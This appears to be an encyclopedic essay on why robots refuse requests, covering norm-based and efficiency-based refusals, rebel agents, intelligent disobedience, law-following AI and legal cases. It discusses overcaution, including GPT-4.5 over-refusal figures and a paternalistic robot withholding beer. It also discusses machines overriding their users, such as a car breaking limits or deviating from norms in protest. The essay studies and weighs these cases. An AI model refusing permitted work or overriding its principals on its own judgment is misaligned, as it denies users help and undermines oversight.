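# Normative and practical reasons for a robot to refuse a request

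## What it means for a robot to refuse a request

A robot refuses a request when it has correctly interpreted what a person wants of it and decides not to do it. Refusal is a fairly young subject in robotics and in machine ethics, the field concerned with building machines that follow legal, ethical and social rules. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, observe that most research equates a good assistive robot with one that complies with its commands. A smaller body of work addresses when a machine should refuse the mistaken, careless and sometimes malicious instructions that people give.

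Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe two refusals that look similar from the outside but have different reasons. In the first, a passenger tells a taxi robot to make an illegal U-turn to arrive sooner, arguing that the street is empty and there are no traffic cameras or police. The robot refuses because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone is watching. In the second, someone asks a cleaning robot to clean up a spill on the floor. The robot is able to do it, and no law or moral rule forbids it, but the robot refuses because the schedule assigns that floor to another cleaning robot, which will get to it later. All the examples in this position paper are invented, and it contains no experiment.

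### Request, goal, norm and refusal

A request is anything a person asks or orders a robot to do, and the person who makes it is the requester. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) uses "directive" for the same range of requests, commands and instructions. "Command" fits only when the requester has authority over the robot, for example as its operator rather than a passer-by.

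A goal is a state of affairs that the robot is working to bring about, such as a clean floor or a passenger delivered to the station. The goal-setter, the person or organisation that gave the robot its goals, need not be the requester. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, a 2017 Scientific American article by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, describes a caretaker robot that accompanies an elderly woman to a park, where she dozes off on a bench. A prankster walks by and orders the robot to buy him a pizza. If the robot has a duty to obey any human, it goes to find a pizza parlour and leaves her alone. The prankster is the requester, but he had no part in setting the robot's goal of looking after the woman.

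A norm is a legal, ethical or social rule that requires, permits or forbids an action in given circumstances. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) defines norms more loosely, as principles that others expect an agent to follow when it acts. (In this literature, an "agent" is usually any system, physical or not, that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.) A request is not a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that norms rest on values or reasons, and that designated mechanisms monitor and punish violations, whereas a user does not have to justify a request and has few sanctions to enforce it. A robot can therefore refuse a request without breaking a rule, and some requests would require it to break one.

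A refusal is a deliberate decision not to carry out a request. It is norm-based when it is justified by a norm that applies to the requested action, as with the U-turn, and efficiency-based when it is justified because complying would disrupt the robot's goals, as with the spill.

The word "deliberate" is important in that definition. Slavkovik and colleagues remark that a non-compliant machine is easy to build, since one that never responds to its users is already non-compliant. They assume that, to refuse, a machine must be able to take in requests, execute them, and examine a request before acting on it. They also assume a chain of command through which the requester can override a refusal and make the robot comply.

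A refusal must be deliberate, so malfunctions and misunderstandings don't count. A robot that doesn't fetch a sandwich because its microphone is broken hasn't decided to refuse. Misunderstandings are harder for an observer to distinguish from refusals. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) notes that a machine with no autonomy cannot intentionally disobey, but may misinterpret an instruction and behave in a way that an observer mistakes for rebellion.

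It is less clear whether a robot that is unable to comply is refusing. Suppose a homeowner asks a robot assistant for a sandwich, but the robot's battery is empty or the kitchen has no food. Slavkovik and colleagues list both cases as examples of refusal, while granting that the machine "does not really have a choice". On the definition above, only a robot that could comply can refuse, so one that answers "I cannot" is reporting a fact about itself or the kitchen. Whether this is called refusal matters little. Briggs and colleagues think it should be uncontroversial that robots may reject commands they are unable to carry out, and attribute the unease about refusal to the other reasons a robot might give.

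A robot can also accept a task and then drop it. Slavkovik and colleagues begin with Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 story about a household robot named Willie. Willie's owner asks for a beer, and Willie answers, "OK, boss." Twenty minutes later there is no beer, and Willie explains that it did intend to bring one but decided to do something else. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer for lack of commitment. Willie's fault is different from refusing, because if it had refused at the start, the owner could have fetched the beer.

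### Five tests for accepting a request

If a robot is to examine requests before acting on them, it needs something to examine them against. The best-known proposal is that of Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, who borrow from linguistics the idea of felicity conditions, the conditions that the context must meet before it is appropriate to accept what a speaker proposes. Most robots of the time that could reject an instruction at all did so for lack of knowledge or lack of ability. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a list that covered every kind of excuse, and arrived at five tests:

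1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do the task?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do the task now, and is it normally able to?
3. **Goal priority and timing.** Is it able to do the task right now?
4. **Social role and obligation.** Does its social role oblige it to do the task?
5. **Normative permissibility.** Would the task violate any normative principle?

The fourth test concerns who is asking, and in what role. In the demonstration software, a person could be a supervisor, whose wishes created an obligation for ordinary tasks, or an administrator, whose wishes also did so for a reserved set of tasks. Briggs and colleagues later gave examples of what goes wrong without such a test. A stranger on the street says "Please follow me", and the robot follows. A resident of a care home asks for help in her room, and the robot goes with her although it was supposed to stay available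 in the common area. In the second case, the robot does have duties towards the resident, but it fails to recognize that her request falls outside its current ones.

The fifth test concerns the action and its consequences. Briggs and Scheutz connect it to the fourth in a single rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and no rule permits it to leave φ undone. Only one principle in the demonstration granted such permission. Under that principle, an action counts as unsafe if it might harm any agent, including the robot itself, and every agent may decline it.

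The demonstration took place on a tabletop with a Nao, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall. A person told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it said "Okay" and complied each time. Then the person told it to walk forward, towards the edge of the table. The robot answered that it could not, because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied, "But, it is unsafe." The person said, "I will catch you." The robot said "Okay", and when the person gave the command a third time, it walked off the edge into the person's hands.

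The two refusals in this exchange have different causes, which the wording doesn't make clear. When the first command came, the robot had no belief that counted against walking forward, so it adopted the goal and started its walking routine. The routine switched on the sonar sensors, which found no surface ahead. The goal failed, and the robot recorded that support was missing and that this had caused the failure. When the second command came, the robot therefore already believed that support was missing. Together with the rule about harm, this belief made the action unsafe, so the robot never adopted the goal. Strictly speaking, the first reply reports an attempt that failed early, and only the second is a full refusal. The rule about harm allows exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot provided one.

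Briggs and Scheutz present this as a proof of concept. They also demonstrated the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing a command because the speaker lacked the right social role, but they had not yet tested the system with ordinary users. In Scientific American, they acknowledge that the robot could detect only that there was a hazard ahead and that it took the promise at face value, so a malicious person could have talked it into walking off the table and let it fall.

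### Rebel agents and intelligent disobedience

Other researchers described the same behaviour in different terms. Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agent" in 2014 for an agent that may refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan because it conflicts with the agent's own motivation. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, the setting was digital games. A player might command a computer-controlled character to steal an item, although the game's designers have made that character law-abiding and good-natured. Such a character would not be believable if it stole without objecting, so the designers have a reason to let it refuse.

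The motive for refusing need not be noble. In a recent experiment by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a simulated player sends a cowardly character across a grid to collect gold. The character may never enter a square that holds a monster, so it walks around monsters where it can and abandons the task if one is on the gold. Over 100 simulated games at each setting, the cowardly character never died and brought back more gold than a fully obedient one, which died in more than half of its games. Cowardice is not a law, an ethical principle or a concern for the character's other work, so the 2014 notion of rebellion includes refusals that are neither norm-based nor efficiency-based.

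*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) uses "rebellion" as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal, rejection of tasks and similar attitudes. Its rebel agents can object to goals that others assign to them, and can also challenge how those others behave. A robot that tries to talk a person out of unethical conduct would therefore be rebelling, even if nobody had asked it for anything. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) uses the term just as broadly. The 2017 paper calls one narrower type of rebellion non-compliance, in which the other party asks for something and the agent declines to adjust its own behaviour. It cites the tabletop robot as an example.

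Slavkovik and colleagues adopt the word "compliance" for two reasons. It limits the topic to refusals of explicit commands, excluding unprompted protest. It also allows an agent to refuse for reasons other than a conflict with its own motivation. A taxi robot, for example, can refuse to make a U-turn because of traffic law, without anyone having to assume that it is motivated to follow that law.

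The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dog training, in which dogs learn to disobey clearly unsafe commands. If a handler tells a dog to go forward while a car approaches, the dog stays where it is, which serves the handler's own aim of crossing the road safely. Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should have the same capacity and presents a five-step model, developed with Peter Stone, of how a machine might exercise it. The machine holds standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out the handler's immediate aim, then infers how the handler plans to achieve it. It checks whether that plan is consistent with both the immediate aim and the standing objectives. If not, it mediates, which may mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command to prevent harm.

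The guide dog's refusal serves the requester. That is hard to claim for the taxi robot, whose passenger wanted to arrive sooner and now will not, or for the cleaning robot, whose requester is left with a puddle. Mirsky's notion of intelligent disobedience extends beyond guide dogs. A highly autonomous machine may show it by departing from the limits under which it operates, and one of Mirsky's examples is a self-driving car that breaks its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. The taxi robot does the opposite, disobeying its passenger in order to follow a rule. Usage is not settled, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues treat rebellion and intelligent disobedience as the same thing.

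### Ten refusals and their grounds

The taxi robot and the cleaning robot are two of ten short examples that Slavkovik and colleagues use to try to sort out the reasons a machine can have for refusing. They label each example and then assign it one of three grounds for refusal.

| Example | Request | Why the robot refuses | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Safety | A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light | A driver is running the red light | Objective |
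| 2.2 Priority | A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water | Another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's robot is not close by | Objective |
| 2.3 Unavailability | A homeowner asks for a sandwich | The robot's battery is empty | Objective |
| 2.4 Inability | A homeowner asks for a sandwich | There is no food in the house | Objective |
| 2.5 Emergency | A passenger who needs a hospital orders an illegal U-turn | The turn is illegal (the passenger then forces the robot to make it) | Normative |
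| 2.6 Robot safety | A passenger asks a taxi robot to drive off-road | The trip is safe for the passenger but will damage the vehicle | Normative |
| 2.7 Lawfulness | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street | The turn is illegal even if nobody sees it | Normative |
| 2.8 Conscientious objection | A user asks an assistant bot to write and send phishing emails | Doing so is immoral | Normative |
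| 2.9 Clash of autonomy | A homeowner asks for a beer | The homeowner is an alcoholic | Normative |
| 2.10 Not my job | Someone asks a cleaning robot to clean a spill | The schedule gives that floor to another robot | Practical |

An objective ground is evidence that the refusal is necessary, for example that the car is running the light or that the battery is flat. A normative ground is a legal or ethical norm that justifies the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues give only one example of a refusal on practical grounds alone. They explain it by efficiency, since the machine meets its goals better if the request does not derail them.

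Slavkovik and colleagues use "practical" to mean efficient, which can mislead a reader who knows the word from philosophy. They mention an earlier division into objective, subjective and practical grounds, which Amika Singh and Munindar Singh trace to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. An objective ground is empirically true, a subjective ground rests on beliefs and intentions, and a practical ground is justified by the social context. An appeal to traffic law would arguably be practical in Habermas's sense, but it is normative in the sense Slavkovik and colleagues use.

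Slavkovik and colleagues also apply their own division to the five tests of Briggs and Scheutz. They classify knowledge and capacity as objective requirements, or requirements of safety, and social role and normative permissibility as normative. They classify goal priority and timing as practical, but add that Briggs and Scheutz did not consider a robot with its own schedule and plan that a request might interfere with.

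## Refusals based on legal and ethical norms

When a taxi robot refuses to make a U-turn because it is illegal, it assumes that a rule against U-turns applies to this vehicle on this street at this hour, that there is no exception, and that no weightier rule overrides it. If any of these assumptions is false, the robot's reason for refusing is invalid.

### When a norm applies

Each norm applies to particular agents. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, imagine a driverless car that blocks a side street so that merging traffic does not hold up an ambulance. A police officer could lawfully block the street, but a civilian car has no authority to do so. Norms also have conditions. A ban on U-turns may hold only at junctions with a sign, or only at certain hours, and a robot that misses the sign will misjudge whether a U-turn is legal.

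Exceptions are harder to build in than rules, because they often come from a different source. Singh and Singh discuss two cases about what patients tell their therapists. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that courts cannot force a therapist to hand over notes of therapy sessions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The psychiatrist had warned some campus police officers but not Tarasoff or her parents, and the Supreme Court of California let the parents' claim proceed. Confidentiality therefore has limits when a patient is about to harm someone. A care robot that refuses to repeat what a resident told it would need those limits built in as well as the rule.

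A higher-ranking norm can also override a lower one. Andrews, a resident of Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except Canadian citizenship. In 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the citizenship requirement violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which ranks above ordinary statutes. A robot could therefore identify and interpret the relevant rule correctly but still be wrong about what the law requires.

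### How legal and ethical norms differ

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people agree widely on the sources of law, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, but much less on the sources of ethics. Someone unsure whether a U-turn is legal, for example, knows where to look. The paper adds that legal rules tend to be worded more clearly than ethical maxims. This difference is one of degree, since "reasonable" is hardly more precise than "fair", and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that standards of reasonableness pervade the law.

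Legal and ethical norms differ more sharply in how disputes over them end. When two people disagree about what a law requires of them, a court can give an answer that binds both, but no institution can do that for a moral disagreement.

Legal and ethical norms also carry different sanctions. A court can impose a fine, damages or prison, while a person who breaks an ethical norm mostly faces blame and loss of trust. Neither kind of sanction has much direct effect on a machine. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues observes that AI agents would by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that help to keep human officials within the law. Either the sanction has to fall on the people responsible for the machine, or the norm has to be built into the machine's design.

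When a company builds ethical norms into a product, its customers can ask whose ethics they are. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator refused to make pictures of a white couple but made pictures of couples of other races, and many people concluded that such products reflected the politics of the companies' employees. O'Keefe and colleagues think that law is a more legitimate constraint, at least in a republic, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts check it. This argument is weaker where a law is unjust. Singh and Singh cite Henry David Thoreau, who held that people have a duty to break a law that would make them agents of injustice to others, and the legal philosopher John Finnis, who thinks people should obey the law unless they have an overriding moral reason not to.

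### The U-turn that nobody would see

The passenger's point that no cameras or police are watching affects the chance of punishment, not whether the turn is legal. It would persuade what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, a loyal machine that breaks the law when doing so serves its user and it expects to get away with it. Such a machine might also treat a fine as the price of the turn. Singh and Singh hold that the legitimacy of a decision should determine the sanction, not the other way around, so on their view the absence of a sanction cannot make the turn legitimate.

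The empty street is a better argument because it concerns the purpose of the rule. A ban on U-turns presumably exists because a turning car endangers or delays other road users, and there seem to be none here. The robot can reply that its sensors may miss a cyclist about to come round the corner, and that a rule without exceptions spares every driver from estimating whether a particular turn is safe.

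These replies don't show that a machine should follow every traffic rule exactly. The workshop report notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car may roll through a stop, although traffic law generally requires a complete one.

Refusing to make the illegal turn is defensible largely because the reasons against refusing are weak. The passenger loses only a few minutes, and wanting to arrive sooner is a self-interested reason. Bertea (2025), in *Doing What the Law Requires by Breaking Mandatory Laws*, observes that even people who defend lawbreaking on principle accept a presumption in favour of obedience when the lawbreaker seeks personal gain.

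### The phishing emails

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender, such as a bank, to steal passwords or money. Slavkovik and colleagues call the assistant bot's refusal to write them conscientious objection, but the bot could equally cite the law, because most legal systems treat phishing as fraud.

Whether a bot refuses on legal or ethical grounds, it has to check that the norm's conditions hold. Some companies pay for simulated phishing emails to test their own staff, and a bot that refuses to help with one applies the norm to a case it does not cover. Machines also make the opposite error and comply with requests they should refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, which refused 85 to 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused and complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of those it should have accepted.

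The term "conscientious objection" fits a bot poorly. Human objectors act on their own beliefs, which the law sometimes accommodates. Muhammad Ali, for example, refused to serve in the Vietnam War, and the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971 because the draft board had given no reason for denying him an exemption. The bot's moral rule, however, comes from its developer. This hardly matters for phishing, which almost nobody defends, but it matters a good deal when the request is lawful and people disagree about its morality.

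A refusal can also break a norm. Singh and Singh discuss the owner of Masterpiece Cakeshop in Colorado, who refused for religious reasons to provide a cake for a same-sex wedding, contrary to the state's anti-discrimination act. They take the case to show that personal values do not excuse discrimination. However, the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018, on the narrow ground that the state's civil rights commission had shown hostility to his religion.

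A machine could discriminate without anyone intending it. The workshop report describes a hypothetical model that has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women. The model might then refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could be unlawful discrimination even though the refusal was meant to prevent a crime.

### The beer and the alcoholic owner

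No law forbids an ordinary adult to drink beer at home, so a robot that refuses to bring its alcoholic owner a beer relies only on an ethical norm. Slavkovik and colleagues take this example from a 2022 paper by Jimin Rhim and colleagues about a roboethics design competition. The refusal is paternalistic because it restricts the owner's choice for the owner's own good.

One reason for a robot to refuse to bring its alcoholic owner a beer is that drinking damages his health, and the robot would be supplying the drink. Addiction also weakens the usual reason for deferring to people's choices, because many alcoholics want to stop drinking but act against that wish when they have a craving. On this view, a robot that withholds the beer does what the owner wants on reflection.

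The argument from autonomy is that the owner is an adult in his own home, making a lawful choice whose risks fall mainly on him. He did not buy the robot to supervise his health. The robot may also be wrong about him, since the label "alcoholic" could be out of date. It is also unclear where such refusals would stop, because the reasoning that lets a robot withhold beer from an alcoholic could also let it withhold cake from a diabetic or climbing boots from someone with a weak heart.

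In a closely parallel case, the robot has to assume a lot before it refuses. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional resident, Mohammed, who has respiratory problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum already at hand. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants cigarettes from it. It finds that this conflicts with its standing objective of protecting his health, so it refuses, then suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

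Paster and colleagues acknowledge three weak points. The bag may hold only a phone, and refusing may worsen Mohammed's depression. They also assume that he shares the goal of protecting his health, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his.

The case for refusing depends on that last assumption. Mohammed's robot can at least cite a house rule, which presumably protects other residents too, but the beer robot has nothing comparable. Good intentions are not enough either. Singh and Singh describe a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application, believing that an expensive house will help, but who may only lock the client into large payments.

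Two changes to the story would strengthen the case for refusing. If the owner were about to drive, the norm would protect other people, and the refusal would no longer be merely paternalistic. If he had told the robot while sober never to bring him alcohol, the robot would be following his own instruction, and the question would be whether he may take it back. Without a fact like these, the argument from autonomy seems stronger, and the robot could voice a concern and bring the beer.

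### Whom the law binds when a machine acts

When a robot cites the law to refuse a request, it is unclear whether the law is addressed to the robot at all, as it would be to a human driver. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, modern law always ultimately directs its commands at human beings. It regulates companies and states through the people who act for them, and animals cannot break it even though they can act.

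In September 2025, the police department of San Bruno, California, reported that its officers had stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver. A California statute passed in 2024 partly addresses this problem by allowing police, from July 2026, to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

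Under such a scheme, when the robot says "this turn is illegal," it means roughly "if I make this turn, the company that built me will be held responsible." That is a legitimate reason to refuse, but the norm then applies to the company, and the robot follows it only because the company designed it to.

### A duty for the machine itself

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to address the machine as well. They want AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when ordered by the person they work for, and otherwise to remain loyal to that person. Their proposal concerns software that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer and leaves robots aside as a separate field, so the phishing bot is closer to their subject than the taxi. But their main reason would also apply to any robot that can read the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

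In their scheme, an AI agent would become a "legal actor". The law would attribute actions to the agent and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. They compare the agent to a knife. We blame the person who commits a stabbing, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically assesses the idea in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and looks for precedents among existing legal entities that lack personhood.

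One objection is that many offences require a mental state such as intent, which a machine may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is arguably, at least in large part, a plan or disposition to further some end and avoid what would frustrate it. A machine could have such a plan or disposition whether or not it has experiences. They also insist that a machine's duties should not relieve its developers and users of theirs.

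O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and case law in ordinary language and to consult lawyers in hard cases, whereas older proposals would have translated a few laws into computer code in advance. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule, but it may not assume that it could bribe the judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon. Prediction is less helpful for rules that rarely come before a court, including many that bind governments.

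They think the case for such machines is strongest in government. Legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to deter them, and an obedient machine would remove the human subordinate who might have refused an unlawful order. They are unsure how far to extend the requirement beyond government, and they do not demand obedience to every law. Refraining from murder matters much more to them than refraining from jaywalking, and they allow that an agent may sometimes take a legal risk.

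The proposal therefore doesn't settle whether the robot should refuse to make the U-turn on the empty street, or how it should interpret rules in general, a question that participants raised at the 2025 workshop. A textualist, who follows the words of a rule, would refuse the turn, while a purposivist, who follows its aim, might allow it. The robot's designer has to choose between these approaches, and every taxi in an identical fleet would then apply that choice.

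### The objection from autonomous weapons

Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued that only humans should make legal judgments. If they are right, a robot should not judge what the law forbids, even to decide whether to refuse a request.

Some critics doubt that machines can reason about law. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that reason and judgment are so difficult to program that fully autonomous weapons would probably be unable to comply reliably with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Evidence about what machines can do goes out of date quickly. According to the workshop report, the language model GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A-pluses in 2025. Exams are very different from battlefield decisions, in which a commander must weigh civilian deaths against military advantage with poor information.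 Still, these results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot reason about law at all.

Other objections concern who may decide to use lethal force, so better software would not resolve them. Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) argues for a duty never to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force unless a human determines, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) holds that the humans using a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. It holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, remain accountable for that determination, and cannot delegate it to a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also holds that accountability cannot pass to machines, and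 notes that US policy requires weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

This objection applies less to refusing than to acting. The duty Asaro describes concerns machines that initiate force, which a weapon does not do when it declines to fire. A taxi that refuses to make a U-turn leaves the decision about the passenger's journey to people, who can appeal to the company or take another car.

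Part of the objection remains, however. If a robot is known to refuse illegal requests, its operator may come to assume that any request it accepts is lawful, and may stop checking. The operator then leaves the legal judgment to the robot after all. A refusal can also do harm, as an old case about a boat and a dock shows.

### When a norm gives way

In the other U-turn case, the passenger needs to get to a hospital. Whether the robot is right to refuse depends on whether the rule still applies in such an emergency.

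The doctrine of necessity sometimes permits an otherwise unlawful act to avert a serious danger. Singh and Singh use the example of *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910). Ploof was on a boat with his family when a storm began, and he tied the boat to Putnam's dock. Putnam's employee untied it. The boat was lost, and the family suffered injuries. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring, so it was not trespass, and that Putnam was in the wrong.

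Putnam resembles the refusing robot. His employee was enforcing a genuine norm, since owners may ordinarily keep strangers off their property, but the storm made this case an exception. A dock robot programmed only to keep unauthorised boats away would have made the same mistake.

Speeding to a hospital is a less clear case than Ploof's mooring. Singh and Singh say that the authorities can overlook it if nobody is harmed, but probably will not if somebody is. They found no case law on it, partly, they think, because officers waive the violation. If necessity covers the hospital U-turn, the turn is lawful and the robot has no legal ground for refusing. If the authorities merely tend to forgive such turns, the norm still applies, and the robot is right about the law even if most people would want it to turn.

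Singh and Singh give four grounds on which an agent might justifiably deviate from a norm, and illustrate each with a driverless car:

- **The interests of the person it serves.** The car crosses a solid line to avoid an accident that might injure its occupant.
- **That person's values.** It drives without headlights at night so that nosy neighbours cannot see when the occupant comes and goes.
- **The public interest.** It blocks a merging vehicle to keep the road clear for an ambulance.
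- **Protest against the norm.** It blocks the path of a foreign dignitary over human rights violations in the dignitary's country.

In discussing court cases, they split the first ground into a person's own interests and those of a client. No court had heard any of the four examples when they wrote. The headlights example is unconvincing because a car with its lights off endangers everyone else on the road for the sake of a little privacy.

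Three tests that Singh and Singh adapt from Habermas distinguish the two U-turns. The grounds alone do not, because arriving sooner is in the passenger's interest in both cases. For the hospital trip, the tests are whether there is evidence of an emergency, whether the robot believes there is one, and whether turning is sensible in the circumstances. A turn that saves ten minutes for someone having a heart attack could pass all three. The same turn into heavy oncoming traffic would fail the third, and the passenger on the empty street has no emergency to justify turning.

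Whether a robot may refuse also depends on what harm it could foresee. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, railway workers helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion made a scale fall on Mrs Palsgraf on the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway was not negligent, because its workers could not have foreseen harm to her. Singh and Singh infer that an agent has no obligation to break a norm when it cannot predict the harm that following the norm would cause. A robot that nobody has told about the heart attack does nothing wrong by refusing the turn.

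Bertea argues that the law itself can sometimes require a person to break a particular law, so breaking a law need not mean that morality has overruled the law. This sounds contradictory only if one equates the law with the orders officials have issued. *Ploof* fits a milder version of the idea, since a court, applying the law, found that the ordinary rule against trespass did not settle the matter. But Bertea deliberately does not specify the conditions under which such an obligation arises, so the argument offers little guidance to someone programming a taxi.

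### What a norm-based refusal must show

Slavkovik and colleagues require a norm-based refusal to cite both the norm that compliance would violate and the reasons for that norm. For the second requirement, they refer to *When and How to Violate Norms*, a 2016 paper by Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil.

When a robot refuses a request because a norm forbids it, naming the norm lets the requester check whether it applies. A passenger who is told that U-turns are banned may know that the ban ends at eight in the evening, and a company that asked for phishing emails may be able to show that they are for a test of its own staff.

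A refusal needs a reason as well as a norm because a norm can apply where it serves little purpose. The rule against phishing protects people from deception, and every real phishing email deceives someone, so the refusal is as well justified as the rule. On the empty street, the reason for the rule is mostly absent, so the robot has to argue that it might have failed to see something and that a rule without exceptions is valuable. On the way to the hospital, the ban protects people from injury and death, but so would the turn, and the robot would have to show that turning is the greater danger. The robot that withholds the beer can give only the owner's own good as its reason, which the owner is better placed than the robot to judge.

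## Refusals based on efficiency

No rule forbids the cleaning robot from mopping up the spill, so it cannot justify refusing by citing a norm that the requester could look up. It refuses because of what it is doing, what it has to do next, and which other machines or people are available. The requester usually cannot see these facts, and the robot may be wrong about them.

### Three efficiency reasons

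Suppose a hospital visitor asks a cleaning robot to fetch a chair. The robot could have any of three efficiency reasons to refuse:

- **The request interrupts a task in progress.** The robot is halfway down a corridor with a wet mop. The chair may well matter more than the corridor, but the moment is bad.
- **The request ranks below other tasks.** The robot has just finished the corridor, so there is nothing to interrupt. It still has two bathrooms and a treatment room to clean, and its goal-setter wants those done first.
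- **Another agent is responsible and will do it.** The cleaning robot is idle, but a different robot in the building fetches furniture.

Slavkovik and colleagues discuss low rank and another agent's responsibility together, under task priority. They mention interruption elsewhere, as one of the events that should prompt a machine to consider whether to comply. Interruption deserves separate treatment because it supports a different reply. A robot that objects only to being interrupted can offer to come in ten minutes, while one with a long list of more important jobs may not get to the chair today.

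The idle robot's refusal only loosely fits the definition of an efficiency-based refusal, since fetching a chair would not disrupt its own work. It might disrupt the fleet's work, because two robots could go for the same chair, or the cleaning robot could be away when someone needs it. A visitor who sees a robot standing still will find it hard to believe that it is refusing for efficiency unless it says who is coming instead.

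### What an interruption costs

If the robot leaves its corridor at once to fetch the chair, switching between the two jobs adds work. The robot has to park the mop where nobody will trip over it, drive to the store room, and then drive back and find the place where it stopped.

The interruption also delays later tasks, by an amount that depends on the slack in the schedule. Suppose the errand takes four minutes and switching adds two minutes each way, so the robot resumes mopping eight minutes late. With five minutes of slack, every later job starts three minutes late until the next gap in the schedule. That delay hardly matters for a waiting room, but it matters a good deal if a treatment room has to be ready when a patient arrives, or if the robot misses its turn at a shared charger and has to wait an hour for the next one.

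Finally, the robot may never resume the first task. Its battery may run down, it may lose the record of where it stopped, or another visitor may ask for something on the way back. Several short errands, each reasonable by itself, can leave the corridor half mopped at the end of the shift. An unfinished task is sometimes worse than one never started, for instance when the robot leaves a wet floor without a warning sign.

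Fetching the chair after finishing the corridor would avoid most of the switching time and the risk of not coming back, but it would still delay later tasks, because the errand takes four minutes whenever the robot runs it. The reasons against interrupting a task are therefore mostly reasons to postpone the request. To justify refusing outright, the robot needs to show that the later tasks cannot be delayed that long.

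### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Even considering a request takes a robot time. Slavkovik and colleagues note that a machine that examined every command would work less efficiently. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), start from the observation that an agent is unlikely to decide rationally if it ignores how long its reasoning takes and how the world changes in the meantime.

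People have too little time to work out the best action at every moment, so they settle some questions in advance by forming intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of how they do this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). An intention differs from a strong desire because it settles the question. Someone who intends to take the nine o'clock train stops weighing the train against the bus and starts working out how to reach the station.

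Intentions also filter new options. People normally don't weigh an option that is incompatible with what they already intend. If a robot intends to finish the corridor by ten, the filter excludes a request at a quarter to ten to fetch something from another building, but not a request to switch off the lights as it passes. The robot will consider the second request on its merits and may still refuse it.

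The robot also learns little about a request's merits when the request fails the filter. It knows that the request clashes with its plan, but not which of the two matters more. If it tells the requester that its own task is more important, it claims to have made a comparison that the filter is meant to avoid.

A filter with no exceptions would be dangerous, because the robot would keep mopping during a fire. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack therefore added an override, which makes the agent reconsider its plan when certain events occur, even though the new option is incompatible with that plan. The designer has to choose these events. The agent keeps stopping to think if there are too many triggers, and carries on with plans that no longer make sense if there are too few.

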